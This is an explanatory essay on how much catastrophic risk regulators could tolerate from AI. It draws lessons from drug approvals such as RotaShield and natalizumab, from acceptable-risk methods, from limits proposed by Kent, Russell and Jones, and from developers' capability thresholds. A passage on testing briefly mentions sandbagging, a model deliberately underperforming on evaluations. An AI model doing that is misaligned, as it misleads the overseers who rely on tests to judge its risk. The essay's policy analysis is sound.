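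Reviewers also accept more uncertainty when the need is greater. For a serious rare disease they may allow smaller trials, because there are too few patients for large ones. They would be unlikely to do so for a mild condition that other drugs already treat.

### From the first volunteers to the general public

Most new drugs go through three phases of trials before approval. In phase 1, researchers give the drug to between 20 and 100 people, often healthy volunteers, to find a safe dose. In phase 2, they try it on up to several hundred patients. In phase 3, they compare it with a placebo or an existing treatment, typically in 300 to 3,000 patients. Researchers give the drug to a larger group only after a smaller one has taken it without unacceptable harm.

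If 3,000 people take a drug in a trial and none of them suffers liver failure, the true rate could still be as high as 1 in 1,000, by the rule of three. A trial of that size would almost certainly reveal a side effect that affects 1 person in 100. But if the true rate were 1 in 10,000, there would be about a 74% chance of seeing no cases. Ruling out that rate would take about ten times as many people. It would take even more if untreated people also get the condition, because researchers would then have to detect a difference between two rates.

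Clinical trials can be too small to reveal all of a drug's dangers, so the FDA continues to collect evidence after approval. It can require the manufacturer to run further studies, add warnings to the label or restrict who may prescribe the drug. Doctors and patients also report suspected side effects. These reports rarely prove that the drug was the cause, but investigators can use them to spot dangers that the trials missed.

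### RotaShield

Rotavirus causes severe diarrhoea in young children. It put about 50,000 Americans in hospital and killed 20 to 40 each year, according to *Suspension of Rotavirus Vaccine After Reports of Intussusception*, from the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention. Worldwide, it killed an estimated 600,000 children under five a year. The FDA licensed RotaShield, the first rotavirus vaccine, in August 1998.

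The trials had produced weak evidence of harm. CDC's *Rotavirus Vaccine (RotaShield®) and Intussusception* reports results from 27 trials of several candidate rotavirus vaccines. Five of 10,054 vaccinated infants developed intussusception, a bowel obstruction in which one part of the gut folds into another, compared with one of 4,633 infants on placebo. The rate was more than twice as high among vaccinated infants, but there were only six cases. Because 68% of the infants were vaccinated, at least five of the six cases would occur in that group about 39% of the time even if the vaccines had no effect on the risk. Investigators found no link, but RotaShield's manufacturer listed intussusception on the label as a possible side effect.

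About 7,000 infants received RotaShield before it was licensed. The vaccine later proved to cause one or two extra bowel obstructions per 10,000 infants, which would mean about one extra case in the trials.

Between December 1998 and June 1999, the national reporting system for vaccine side effects received ten reports of the obstruction after RotaShield. It had received four for all other vaccines combined in the previous eight years. Most of the new cases followed the first dose, and most began within a week of a dose. The CDC started two studies. On 16 July, when it had 15 reports, it recommended suspending use of the vaccine. The studies found that, three to seven days after the first dose, infants were at least 30 times as likely to have an obstruction as unvaccinated infants. The manufacturer withdrew RotaShield that October.

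Vaccinating all of the roughly four million babies born in the United States each year would have caused 400 to 800 obstructions, from which almost all infants recover fully with prompt treatment. A vaccine that prevented even a few per cent of the 50,000 hospital stays would have prevented more stays than it caused. The advisory committees nonetheless withdrew their recommendation, because the obstruction is serious and most of the severe complications of rotavirus seemed preventable with rehydration drinks. *The First Rotavirus Vaccine and the Politics of Acceptable Risk* (2012), a history based on meeting transcripts and interviews with officials, found that officials also withdrew it because they were worried about public confidence in vaccination as a whole, at a time of several unrelated vaccine controversies.

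The American decision also affected poorer countries, where far more children were dying of rotavirus. *Balancing safety, efficacy and cost*, a later commentary, accepts that the withdrawal was prudent for the United States but suggests that failing to deploy the vaccine elsewhere may have led to millions of deaths over a decade. That figure is possible but near the upper end of the plausible range. *Mortality reduction benefits and intussusception risks of rotavirus vaccination*, a model of 135 low- and middle-income countries, estimated that vaccination could prevent 18% to 41% of rotavirus deaths. At 600,000 deaths a year, that would be 1.1 to 2.5 million lives saved over ten years, but only if nearly every country had vaccinated from the start.

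Manufacturers tested two successor vaccines on more than 60,000 infants each and found no link with the obstruction. *Global Experience With Rotavirus Vaccines* reports that routine use later revealed one to six extra cases per 100,000 infants, a risk too small for those trials to detect. Health authorities kept recommending both vaccines. In the 135-country model, vaccination prevents at least 35,000 deaths a year and causes at most 213.

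### Natalizumab

Natalizumab, sold as Tysabri, treats multiple sclerosis, a disease in which the immune system damages the brain and spinal cord. The FDA approved it in November 2004, but its makers withdrew it three months later after two trial patients developed progressive multifocal leukoencephalopathy (PML), a viral brain infection that often kills or severely disables. Pharmacy Times (2007) reports that investigators then found a third case in a trial of the drug for Crohn's disease.

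Russell Katz, who directed the FDA's neurology division, put the risk at about 1 in 1,000 for patients treated for up to two years, MDedge reported. Three cases among roughly 3,000 trial patients give that rate, but with so few cases the 95% confidence interval is wide, from about 1 in 5,000 to 1 in 350. Katz added that nobody knew how to predict, prevent or treat the infection, other than by stopping the drug.

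The benefit was also large. In AFFIRM, the drug's main two-year trial, 17% of patients on natalizumab had a lasting increase in disability, compared with 29% on placebo. For every 1,000 people treated, about 120 avoided that decline and one could be expected to develop the brain infection. In March 2006, an FDA advisory panel voted unanimously to bring the drug back, although agency staff had called the risk "not well quantified". Five of the panel's 12 members opposed allowing natalizumab as a first treatment, according to Psychiatric Times.

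The FDA let the drug return on 5 June 2006 with restrictions. FDA's *Natalizumab (marketed as Tysabri)* (2006) says the drug was meant for patients whom other treatments had failed or harmed, and that they should take it without other drugs that alter the immune system. Doctors had to enrol each patient in a programme, explain the danger and get a brain scan before the first dose. They then checked the patient at three months, at six months and every six months after that. The company also had to follow 5,000 patients for five years. Since nobody could prevent the infection, these rules relied on reserving the drug for people with more to gain and catching cases early.

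Early results understated the drug's risk. In 2008 the FDA reported no new cases in the United States, where about 7,500 patients had taken the drug for more than a year. By the rule of three, that suggested a rate below 1 in 2,500. But only about 3,300 of those patients had taken it for at least eighteen months, and the risk turned out to grow with longer treatment. By September 2013 there had been 401 cases worldwide, according to slides published by the National Academies. Doctors could by then estimate a patient's own risk from the length of treatment, any earlier use of drugs that suppress the immune system, and a blood test for antibodies to the virus.

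The FDA accepted a harm from natalizumab that was about ten times as frequent as RotaShield's, and far deadlier, because the patients were already ill and had few alternatives. The agency could not have reached both decisions by applying a single numerical limit.

### Proposals for drug-style approval of AI

The idea of approving AI models the way regulators approve medicines predates the current debate. *Safe before sale* (2023), from the Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research body, drew lessons from the FDA for regulating foundation models, the general-purpose models that other products are built on. *Certified Safe* (2024) called for serious consideration of an approval system for frontier models, but recommended that regulators lay the groundwork first.

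In May 2026 Kevin Hassett, a White House economic adviser, said the government might allow AI models to be released only once "proven safe, just like an FDA drug", according to Bloomberg Government's *White House Prepares Order to Boost AI Security, Hassett Says* (2026). The technology industry and other White House officials objected. President Trump's order the following month set up a voluntary review and stated that it did not authorise mandatory licensing. In October Geoffrey Hinton, the Nobel laureate and neural-network pioneer, also said that AI companies should have to convince a regulator that a product is safe before releasing it, according to IT之家's *“AI教父”辛顿提议AI行业建立FDA式审批机制* (2026), a Chinese report of a podcast interview. He noted that drug companies spend about a billion dollars doing this.

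Hinton's proposal would require developers to prove that a model is safe, rather than requiring regulators to prove that it is dangerous. This matters most when evidence is missing, because the model would then be held back instead of released. Drug companies can meet this burden because there is broad agreement on what a good trial looks like, but there is no such agreement for AI. Just Security's *Trump Drew the Right Map for AI Oversight* (2026) argues that cybersecurity is an exception, since a model either exploits a software flaw or does not, and recommends mandatory pre-release review in that area. Such a review would show what a model can do, but reviewers would still have to judge how much harm would follow and what benefits would offset it.

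Developers already release some models in stages. In spring 2026 Anthropic gave its Claude Mythos Preview model only to selected technology companies, because it could find and potentially exploit software vulnerabilities, MeriTalk reported. A drug trial also starts with a small group, but patients in a phase 3 trial resemble the drug's later users more closely than trusted companies resemble the criminals who might later misuse a model. A first stage without misuse is therefore weak evidence that a wider release would be safe from it. The first stage may still reveal accidents and give defenders time to repair their software.

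A developer can withdraw a model that runs on its own servers faster than a manufacturer can recall a vaccine, but it cannot recall a model once other people have downloaded its weights, the numbers that encode what the model has learned. Withdrawal also depends on somebody noticing the harm. Doctors can recognise and report a bowel obstruction after a vaccination, while a person who uses a model to plan an attack has good reason to hide what they are doing.

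The FDA approves a drug for a stated use, but a general-purpose model has no single use. The AI Now Institute, an American research organisation, considers FDA-style review most workable for specific applications, such as a tool that reads medical scans. It warns that identifying every possible harm of the underlying models in advance may be too difficult. Controlled trials are also harder to run for AI models than for drugs. Researchers can compare volunteers who use a model with volunteers who don't, but they cannot test its effects on a whole society this way because they have no identical society without the model for comparison.

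Patients who took natalizumab had been told about the risk of a brain infection and chose to accept it. People killed in an epidemic that someone had started with an AI's help would not have made such a choice, and whether a whole population can consent to a risk is a separate problem. Drug regulation offers a partial precedent for considering harm to outsiders. When the FDA reviews opioid painkillers, it counts misuse, addiction and accidental exposure among people who were never prescribed them, and it can estimate those harms from years of records.

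### The cost of delay

A regulator who delays a useful product also causes harm, though the victims are harder to identify. *An FDA for AI Would Make America Less Safe*, an advocacy essay prompted by Hassett's remarks, uses beta blockers as its example. The FDA first approved the heart drug propranolol in 1968, three years after it became available in Europe, and did not approve it for high blood pressure until 1978. The essay cites estimates of thousands of deaths a year from such delays. It argues that officials are too cautious because the public blames them when they approve a harmful drug but not when people die waiting for a good one. It adds that start-ups, unlike large companies, cannot afford a long approval process.

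The essay also contrasts the 10 to 15 years needed to develop a drug with the 10 to 15 months an AI model may last. That comparison exaggerates the delay, because those years include discovery, laboratory work and trials, and the FDA's own review usually takes about a year. Even so, a one-year review would take up most of the model's useful life. The essay wants regulators to count delayed benefits, which the FDA's framework already does on paper, since reviewers have to consider what patients lack without the drug.

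Suppose a new model would save 10,000 lives a year through better medical care, so delaying it six months for a review would lead to 5,000 deaths. Suppose it also has a 1 in 10,000 chance of enabling a catastrophe that kills 100 million people, or 10,000 expected deaths. A review that halved that chance would save 5,000 lives on average, the same number lost to the delay. If the chance were 1 in 1,000, the review would save ten times as many lives as were lost to the delay, and if it were 1 in 100,000, it would save only a tenth as many. Regulators had three cases from which to estimate natalizumab's risk at 1 in 1,000, but there are no cases from which to estimate the chance of an AI catastrophe.

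## Ways of choosing an acceptable level, and the figures proposed

A regulator deciding how high a chance of AI catastrophe to allow must make a judgement about values, even if the chance itself can be estimated perfectly. Researchers have developed four main ways to make that judgement. They infer a limit from the risks people already accept, ask people what they would accept, weigh costs against benefits in money, or copy a limit from another industry. All four were first applied to ordinary hazards such as mines, cars and power stations, and they give very different answers for a harm that could kill everyone.

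### Risks people already accept

In 1969 the American engineer Chauncey Starr tried to use accident statistics to work out how much risk society tolerates. He assumed that a society's record of deaths from mining, driving and flying reveals how much danger it will accept in return for the benefits. Otway and Cohen (1975), in *Revealed Preferences*, set out his three main findings. People seemed to accept voluntary risks about 1,000 times as readily as risks imposed on them. The acceptable risk seemed to rise with the cube of the benefit, so an activity twice as beneficial could be eight times as dangerous. People also seemed to judge other risks against the death rate from disease.

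Otway and Cohen fitted new curves to Starr's data and got different rules. For voluntary activities, risk rose with the benefit to the power of 1.8. For involuntary ones, Starr had only four data points, and he had placed one of them, natural hazards, arbitrarily because it had no benefit. Without that point, the power was about six. Doubling the benefit would therefore multiply the acceptable risk by about 3.5 for voluntary activities and about 64 for involuntary ones. Otway and Cohen also showed that the benefit of electricity, which Starr valued at about $1,000 per person per year, came to about $100 by another reasonable method.

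The main objection is that people may put up with a risk they never agreed to. A miner, for example, may have misjudged the danger or had no other job to go to. Better data would not remove this objection, which also applies to the Tokyo Bay and Canvey Island comparisons. It is especially serious for AI. The fact that more than a billion people use AI does not show that they accept a chance of catastrophe, since many have never considered one and nobody can avoid the risk by declining to use a chatbot.

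### Asking people directly

In 1978 the psychologist Baruch Fischhoff and his colleagues asked volunteers to rate the risks and benefits of 30 activities and technologies, and to say how safe each should be. The volunteers thought most of the existing risks were too high, which contradicts Starr's assumption that people have accepted the risks they live with. They would accept more risk from activities they considered more beneficial. When other researchers repeated the exercise nearly forty years later, people ranked the risks in almost the same order, so such answers are fairly stable.

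Fischhoff later explained in *Acceptable Risk* (1994) that a regulator cannot simply put each decision to the public, because people need long interviews to form an informed view of a trade-off and some technologies affect everyone on the planet. Experts cannot answer on the public's behalf either, because they disagree about what the public wants. At best, researchers can learn what kinds of trade-off most people would accept. With AI, they would have to ask about events whose likelihood specialists dispute, and few people have a settled opinion on whether a one-in-a-million risk is acceptable but a one-in-100,000 risk is not.

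### Counting costs and benefits

Cost-benefit analysis puts a price on deaths so that a regulator can compare them with a technology's benefits. Economists usually derive the price from people's choices about small risks. If workers accept an extra $1,000 a year for a job with an extra 1 in 10,000 chance of death, then 10,000 such workers together receive $10 million for one expected death. Economists call that sum the value of a statistical life. Supporters of the method want governments to spend money where it prevents the most harm. Zeckhauser and Viscusi argue in *Risk Within Reason* that a society that ignores cost-effectiveness spends too much for too little improvement in health.

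Fischhoff objected that totals hide who gains and who loses. A project can pass the test if the winners gain enough to compensate the losers, even if they never do so. He proposed that society accept a technology only if its benefits outweigh its risks for every member. A factory might pass his test for a worker who chooses to live beside it for the cheap housing and short commute, but might fail it for a child whose parents cannot afford to move away.

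Extinction adds two more difficulties. Nobody would be left to pay or receive compensation. The price is also based on what people accept for small risks and may not hold for large ones, since someone who takes $1,000 for a 1 in 10,000 chance of death would probably not take $10 million for certain death.

### Copying limits from other industries

The last method is to borrow the limit used for an activity with similar stakes. *Upper Bounds on Tolerable Risk*, a forum post written with AI in mind, collects dozens of such limits. European standards for ordinary homes and offices set a target of less than about a 1 in 800,000 chance of structural failure per year. For grandstands and concert halls, where a collapse could kill many people, the target is 1 in 10 million. An American rocket launch may expose the most endangered member of the public to a risk of no more than 1 in 1 million.

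A risk of one in a million is a common limit, but it has no deep scientific basis. Econlib traces it to the FDA's search for a number that was essentially zero. Each of us has roughly that chance of dying in any given hour.

A number borrowed from another field is separated from the reasons for it, such as aviation's assumption that an aircraft has 100 failure conditions. When the US Environmental Protection Agency surveyed existing standards in the 1980s, it found no single level of risk that was acceptable in every case. Fischhoff thought the acceptable level should vary, because technologies, like drugs, differ in their benefits.

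### Two ordinary limits applied to the whole world

If a regulator limited each person's risk of death from AI to one in a million per year, the limit would permit 8,000 expected deaths a year among eight billion people. If the whole risk came from a single event that would kill everyone, each person's chance of death would equal the chance of the event, so the limit would permit a one-in-a-million chance of extinction every year.

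A regulator could start from the British criterion for large accidents, which allows 50 deaths in one accident at most once in 5,000 years. Multiplying frequency by deaths gives 0.01 deaths a year. If that product has to stay the same for larger accidents, the permitted chance of killing eight billion people is 0.01 divided by eight billion, or about 1.25 in a trillion per year.

The first limit is 800,000 times as lenient as the second. The individual limit permits more deaths when more people are exposed, while the extended British criterion permits 0.01 expected deaths a year however many people are exposed. Both would permit one accident that kills 10,000 people every million years. The individual limit is stricter for smaller accidents and more lenient for larger ones.

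Neither rule was meant for extinction. Limits on individual risk protect people who live near a hazard, on the assumption that the rest of society will survive to treat the injured, compensate families and tighten the rules. Extending the 50-death criterion to the whole world means multiplying the death toll by 160 million. The permitted chance of extinction is then 1.25 in a trillion if the permitted probability falls in proportion to the number of deaths (a slope of 1), but about 8 in a billion trillion if it falls with the square of that number (a slope of 2).

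### Kent's question about particle colliders

Physicists faced the question of acceptable catastrophic risk before AI researchers did. In 1999, a particle collider planned at Brookhaven National Laboratory in New York alarmed the public. In the most discussed scenario, it would create a "killer strangelet", a hypothetical particle that would turn ordinary matter into more of itself until it had consumed the Earth. Physicists had good theoretical reasons to think this impossible. They also knew that cosmic rays had been causing similar collisions for billions of years, and the Moon and stars had survived. From the observed rate of exploding stars, one group calculated that the chance of catastrophe over the collider's ten-year life was below 2 in 100 million, which they called a safe and stringent bound.

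Adrian Kent, a Cambridge physicist, replied that nobody had seriously asked how low such a bound needed to be. Kent (2003) pointed out in *A critical look at risk assessments for global catastrophes* that 2 in 100 million multiplied by six billion people is 120 expected deaths. He did not think the collider would kill anyone, since the true risk could well have been zero, but he questioned whether the bound was reassuring by itself. No government would have approved the collider if it were certain to kill 120 members of the public. A small chance of killing everyone, with the same expected deaths, is at least as bad, provided that one large disaster is no better than the same number of separate deaths. Multiplying the bound by the world's population is ordinary practice in risk analysis, although the head of the panel assessing a similar experiment at CERN, the European physics laboratory,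 called it "absurd".

Kent then worked out a limit consistent with British policy on nuclear waste. Operators of disposal sites had to keep reducing the risk to the most exposed people until it was below one in a million per year, and the accidents in question would typically kill fewer than ten people. Kent took five deaths as typical and lowered the limit in proportion to the higher death toll from extinction, which gave a chance of extinction well below one in a million billion per year. This is about a thousand times as strict as the extended 50-death criterion, which also scales up a British safety rule in the same way, because the waste policy permits far fewer expected deaths.

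Kent considered several objections. One was the "asteroid test" proposed by some physicists, under which an artificial risk is acceptable if it is smaller than the natural risk of extinction from an asteroid, roughly one in 100 million to one in a billion per year. Kent thought that an unavoidable danger could not justify adding an avoidable one, just as a company that killed 10,000 people a year could not excuse itself by pointing out that everybody dies eventually. He took the benefits of research more seriously. He conceded that they might justify running a risk, but said they could not make the risk negligible, as the physicists had claimed it was.

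Another objection was that such strict limits would stop all progress. Kent answered that further research before the collider started could almost certainly have lowered the bound a great deal. That answer works less well for AI. The physicists could use the Moon's survival as evidence because similar collisions had already occurred naturally. Advanced AI has no such natural precedent, so a developer cannot get a one-in-a-billion bound, let alone Kent's stricter one, in the same way.

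### Figures proposed for AI

Schuett and colleagues wrote in 2025 that it was still unclear which thresholds would be appropriate for advanced AI. Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley, has offered one of the few explicit numbers. He told a newspaper that if one nuclear meltdown in 10 million years is acceptable, an acceptable chance of extinction must be between one in 100 million and one in a billion (Whitworth 2025, *We could coexist with superintelligent AI. But we don't understand the risks*). He concluded that today's systems are "100,000 to a million times too dangerous to allow".

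The reasoning is easy to follow, but the starting figure is open to question. The American core-damage benchmark allows a risk a thousand times as high as the meltdown figure Russell gave in the interview. According to Koch's *The men who made AI think it might kill us all*, Russell has elsewhere started from one in a million and compared his limit for extinction with the risk from asteroids. From either of his starting figures, he treats extinction as only 10 to 100 times as bad as a meltdown. Scaling by deaths, as Kent did, would have given a far lower limit. Russell's limit permits between 8 and 80 expected deaths a year, so in practice it is equivalent to the asteroid test, and Kent's objection applies to it.

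Russell's multiples imply that the present risk is about 1 in 1,000 per year. Whitworth cites heads of AI companies who have put the chance of catastrophe at 10% to 25%, without giving a period. A 10% chance spread over a century comes to 1 in 1,000 per year. If the danger falls within the next decade, the gap between the yearly risk and Russell's limit is ten times as large as he said. The executives' figures are personal guesses, but even if they were a thousand times too high, the risk would still exceed Russell's limit.

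*Upper Bounds on Tolerable Risk* tabulates engineering standards and argues that tolerance for AI risk should be considerably lower than for the collapse of a skyscraper, because everyone's life is at stake and there would be no second chance. Under the European standard for the most critical buildings, that means well below 1 in 10 million per year. The post does not propose a specific figure, partly because its author fears that regulators who demand one will get "fake low probabilities backed up by clever experiments". It recommends abundant caution over precise estimates, and says developers should reduce risk as far as is reasonably practicable.

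The most detailed recommendations come from the University of California, Berkeley. *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (Raman, Madkour and colleagues, 2025) covers eight kinds of harm, from weapons and cyberattacks to discrimination and mass unemployment. It recommends "good, not perfect" thresholds that err on the side of safety, because evidence is scarce and the worst harms have to be prevented rather than repaired. It advises leaving a margin, for instance by setting the limit at halfway to human expert ability for a model that anyone will be able to download. It also suggests requiring the upper end of a test result's confidence interval, not just the average, to stay below the threshold.

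Most of their thresholds describe what a model can do, such as being substantially more useful than books and the internet to someone planning a chemical or biological attack. Where they illustrate a limit on likelihood, they leave the numbers blank, as in a "z% increase in the likelihood of loss-of-control scenarios". One of the few figures they give is for discrimination, where a ratio of 0.8 to 1.2 between groups' outcomes typically indicates little disparity. Regulators have long experience of measuring discrimination and none of measuring loss of control, so it is honest to leave those numbers blank, though someone still has to set them.

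Raman and her co-authors hold that no benefit can justify an intolerable risk, but that regulators may weigh benefits against lower risks. A developer could not, for example, justify exceeding the limit by promising a cure for cancer. The exact position of the limit is therefore very important, because benefits count only for risks below it. NDTV's *Chernobyl-scale disaster warning in AI pioneer Stuart Russell's note to world* reports that Russell, too, wants a separate limit for each type of consequence.

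### Jones's trade-off between growth and extinction

In *The A.I. Dilemma* (Jones, 2023), Stanford economist Charles Jones weighs the benefits of AI against the risk of extinction. He starts from a value of a statistical life of about $10 million for a 40-year-old American with 40 years left to live. This makes a year of life worth $250,000, about six times what an average American consumes in a year.

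Jones supposes that each year of using advanced AI raises everyone's consumption by 10% but carries a 1% chance of killing everyone. If a life is worth six years' consumption, a 1% chance of losing it is an expected loss of 6% of a year's consumption. This is less than the 10% gain, so society should use the AI. If the chance is 2%, the expected loss is 12% and society should stop at once. Jones says he made up both risk figures to illustrate the trade-off.

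As people grow richer, extra money adds less to their lives and they have more to lose by dying. The gamble stops being worthwhile once a year of life is worth ten times annual consumption. How soon this happens depends on how quickly the value of extra money falls, which economists describe with a number called γ (gamma). If γ is 1, each doubling of consumption adds the same amount of wellbeing. Society should use the AI for 40 years, until consumption has risen 55-fold, and accept a one-in-three total chance of extinction. If γ is 2, it should stop after four and a half years, with consumption up by 57% and a total risk of 4%. If γ is 3, the total risk is only 2%.

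A second version of the model replaces the yearly risk with a single gamble. Society either continues with 2% growth or adopts AI and faces a one-time chance of extinction. The table gives the highest chance that it should accept:

| What AI brings if humanity survives | γ close to 1 | γ = 2 | γ = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% growth a year | 35% | 4.9% | 1.9% |
| Unlimited consumption at once | 93% | 7.1% | 2.6% |
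| 10% growth and half the death rate | 57% | 29% | 26.5% |

The middle column, where γ is 2, shows why unlimited wealth makes so little difference. If death scores 0 and an average American year scores 6, no amount of money can raise a year above 7. Jones discounts the future at 2% a year in this case, to allow for impatience, births and deaths. The future is then worth a total of 325 with ordinary growth, about 342 with fast growth and 350 with unlimited wealth. Fast growth is worth the risk only if the chance of survival is above 325/342, or about 95%.

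The benefit of longer lives has no such limit. If AI also halved the death rate, doubling life expectancy from 100 to 200 years, society should accept a chance of extinction above one in four, even with γ at 2 or 3. People would then be trading one risk of death for another, and each year gained would be worth as much as the one before.

Even Jones's cautious results are far above Russell's limit, mainly because the model assumes enormous benefits and only one way to get them. Jones acknowledges that it may be better to wait until safety research has lowered the risk. If the same benefits would still be available in twenty years at a tenth of the danger, adopting AI now gains only twenty years of benefits, and the acceptable risk is much smaller. *Modifying Jones' AI Dilemma Model*, a forum post, also points out that the analysis assumes society can make a collective decision about AI, which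 it calls "a big if".

Jones notes that rich and poor people would judge the gamble differently. With γ at 2 and a 1% yearly risk, someone who consumes half the American average would lose 2.5% of a year's consumption and gain 10%, so the gamble is attractive. Someone who consumes twice the average would lose 13%, so the gamble is a bad one. AI would therefore fail Fischhoff's test, which requires the benefits to outweigh the risks for every person, even if it passed a cost-benefit test for society.

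### Future generations and very large disasters

Extinction would also prevent future generations from existing. Kent roughly estimated that this would mean the loss of 10¹⁷ future lives, ten million times the number of people alive at once, assuming that ten billion people at a time live for 100 years each and that humanity lasts for the billion years the Earth has left. Counting all these lives equally tightens his limit by the same factor, to one in 10²² per year. British policy on nuclear waste gives this view some support, because it requires at least as much protection for people in the future as for people today.

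However, that policy protects people who will exist, whereas extinction would prevent future people from existing. Kent admitted that it is hard to say who bears that loss. He suggested asking whether the death of everyone would be far worse than the death of almost everyone, leaving survivors who could rebuild. The immediate death tolls are nearly equal, so anyone who thinks it would be far worse must place a high value on future lives or on humanity's continuation. People who disagree have little reason to tighten the limit for the sake of either.

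In Jones's model, giving future people more weight can either lower or raise the acceptable risk. If AI brings only wealth, the acceptable risk falls towards zero as their weight increases, because they would eventually have been rich anyway. If AI also halves the death rate, the acceptable risk can rise above 90%, because so many future people would enjoy longer lives. The higher figure depends on adding up wellbeing across everyone who ever lives, so that a larger population counts as a gain. People who reject that way of counting can reject the figure, but they also lose part of the case for Kent's strictest limit.

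Aversion to large disasters is a separate reason for a stricter limit, and it applies even if only living people count. A global disaster, unlike an ordinary one, might leave no one to help and rebuild. Jones's model treats a 10% chance of extinction as no worse than the certain death of 10% of the population, because each person's chance of dying is the same. He notes that many people would not consider the two equal, and that their view would lead to lower limits. American nuclear advisers proposed an exponent of 1.2 in 1980. Using it as the slope would make the extended 50-death criterion about 44 times as strict for extinction.

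The case against giving extra weight to accidents with many deaths is that each death is equally bad for the person who dies, however many others die. A regulator who spends heavily to prevent one accident that would kill 1,000 people may have less money to prevent 1,000 accidents that would kill one person each. This argument is strong for chemical plants, where survivors recover and society continues, but weaker for extinction, because no society would be left to benefit from the money saved.

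## Capability thresholds as stand-ins for risk limits

Most developers define their limits by what a model can do, because they can test that more easily than they can estimate the chance of a catastrophe. Setting a capability threshold still involves a judgement about risk, since the developer assumes that a model below it adds little danger and that certain safeguards will make a model above it safe enough.

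### From ability to residual risk

A model's capabilities lead to harm through misuse only if someone who wants to hurt people obtains access to the model, gets its help, and carries out an attack that would otherwise have failed. Safeguards stop some of these attempts, and the rest make up the residual risk. In a malfunction, the model itself takes the harmful action, without a malicious user.

Suppose ten groups a year would use a model to plan a biological attack that kills at least 1,000 people. Without AI, each group has a 1 in 10,000 chance of success. With a model that has no safeguards, the chance is 1 in 1,000. The model raises each group's chance by 9 in 10,000, which adds a risk of 9 in 1,000 a year across all ten. If safeguards keep nine groups in ten from getting useful help, the added risk falls to 9 in 10,000 a year, or about one extra attack every 1,100 years.

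A capability test helps to estimate only the rise from 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 1,000, and only indirectly, because testers observe exam answers or laboratory work, not attacks. The number of groups depends on conditions outside the laboratory. With 100 groups instead of ten, the risk would be ten times as high, although the model and its test scores would be the same.

The Frontier Model Forum's *Risk Taxonomy and Thresholds for Frontier AI Frameworks* (2025) explains that developers typically use two thresholds in sequence. The first, an enabling capability threshold, marks an ability that could lead to extreme harm without safeguards. The second, an acceptable deployment threshold, is the condition the model, with its safeguards, must meet before release. Only the second limits the risk that remains after safeguards are added, and developers state it much more vaguely than the first.

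### From a biology test to a release decision

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) sets out each step from testing a model to releasing it. In biology and chemistry, a model reaches OpenAI's High level if it gives novices "meaningful counterfactual assistance" in creating a known threat. The framework defines a novice as anyone with a basic technical background in a relevant field, and measures this assistance against what that person could do with the tools available in 2021.

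1. OpenAI runs automated tests on a version of the model that rarely refuses. The questions cover five stages of making a weapon, from the first idea to its release, and include laboratory troubleshooting. OpenAI decides in advance which scores suggest that the model may have reached the threshold.
2. The Safety Advisory Group, a committee of OpenAI leaders, reviews the results. It can decide that the model has or has not crossed the threshold, or ask for more evidence, such as expert testing or a laboratory study.
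3. If the model has crossed the threshold, staff list the ways in which the planned release could lead to severe harm. They match each one with safeguards, such as refusals, monitoring or restricted access, and assess the risk that remains.
4. The committee judges whether the safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm. It can recommend release, further testing or stronger safeguards, and OpenAI's leadership makes the final decision.

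A capability threshold could start from the Virology Capabilities Test, which asks about practical laboratory problems. According to a February draft framework from xAI (2025), expert virologists averaged 22.1% on questions in their own areas, while the best AI model of January 2025 scored 35.4%. A developer whose model scores 35% knows that it beats the average specialist on these questions, but not whether a novice could use its answers to make a virus, since the novice may lack equipment, materials or manual skill.

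The Frontier Model Forum's *Frontier AI Biosafety Thresholds* (2025) warns that information alone may not be enough to create a biological threat. It recommends using the threshold mainly to decide when to assess a model further or add safeguards. It also says researchers do not yet know which combination of evidence shows that a model has crossed the threshold.

Tests can also make a model look less capable than it is. OpenAI treats the result of any single round of testing as a lower bound on the model's ability, because users may later find better tools or ways of prompting it. A model might also deliberately do badly on a test, which researchers call sandbagging. In that case OpenAI would either work around the behaviour or use a cautious upper estimate of the model's ability.

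### How four companies define their limits

OpenAI counts a harm as severe if it kills or gravely injures thousands of people, or if it costs the economy hundreds of billions of dollars. A risk threshold also needs a limit on the probability of such harm, but OpenAI gives only the phrase "sufficiently minimize". Two committees could therefore agree that a release carries a 1 in 10,000 chance of severe harm and still disagree about whether the safeguards suffice.

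OpenAI rates a model High if it significantly increases an existing danger, and Critical if it creates a new kind of danger with no ready precedent. A High model needs adequate safeguards before release, while a Critical model needs them even during development. In biology, a model is Critical if it could help an expert develop a highly dangerous new threat, or could make a biological threat from start to finish without human intervention. One of the few numerical thresholds is for AI research, where a model is Critical if it lets OpenAI make a generation's worth of progress in a fifth of the time it took in 2024, and keeps up that pace for several months. This threshold measures the speed of research, so somebody still has to judge how much danger that speed would bring.

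In May 2026 OpenAI published a second document, the *Frontier Governance Framework*, to explain how it meets new legal requirements. OpenAI (2026) said the older framework remained the foundation of its approach. The new one counts a risk as severe if a model could materially contribute to more than 50 deaths or $1 billion of damage in one incident. The older framework's "thousands" of deaths is at least 40 times as many, yet the new document's upper two tiers for biology repeat the older High and Critical thresholds almost word for word. The nearly unchanged wording suggests that OpenAI did not calculate its capability thresholds from an amount of harm, although the same ability might be the right trigger for both definitions, since a weapon that can kill thousands can also kill 50.

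The new document describes a useful safety margin. OpenAI says it has treated models as having crossed a threshold when it could not rule this out, even without direct evidence of it. Missing evidence then leads to more safeguards, much as it would delay approval of a drug.

Google DeepMind uses critical capability levels. It identifies the main foreseeable ways a model could cause severe harm, then sets each level at the minimum abilities a model would need to cause it. Its 2025 level for biology concerned models that could "significantly assist" someone with few resources. Under Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), published in April, a model reaches the level if its help to people with low to medium resources results in "additional expected harm at severe scale", compared with a world without generative AI. Expected harm is likelihood multiplied by severity, so the new wording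 is closer to a risk threshold, but Google gives no figure for how much additional harm is too much. Google also added tracked capability levels, which cover harm that is significant but not severe.

When a model reaches a critical level, Google's staff write a safety case, a structured argument that the remaining risk is acceptable, and an internal body decides whether to accept it. That body may consider how well the safeguards work, how widely Google will release the model, how often people have attempted similar misuse and what rival models can already do. Google concedes that its assessments "will often involve some level of subjective analysis", and wants proportionate safeguards that balance safety with innovation. Britain's ALARP test gives extra weight to safety in that balance, but Google gives no comparable rule.

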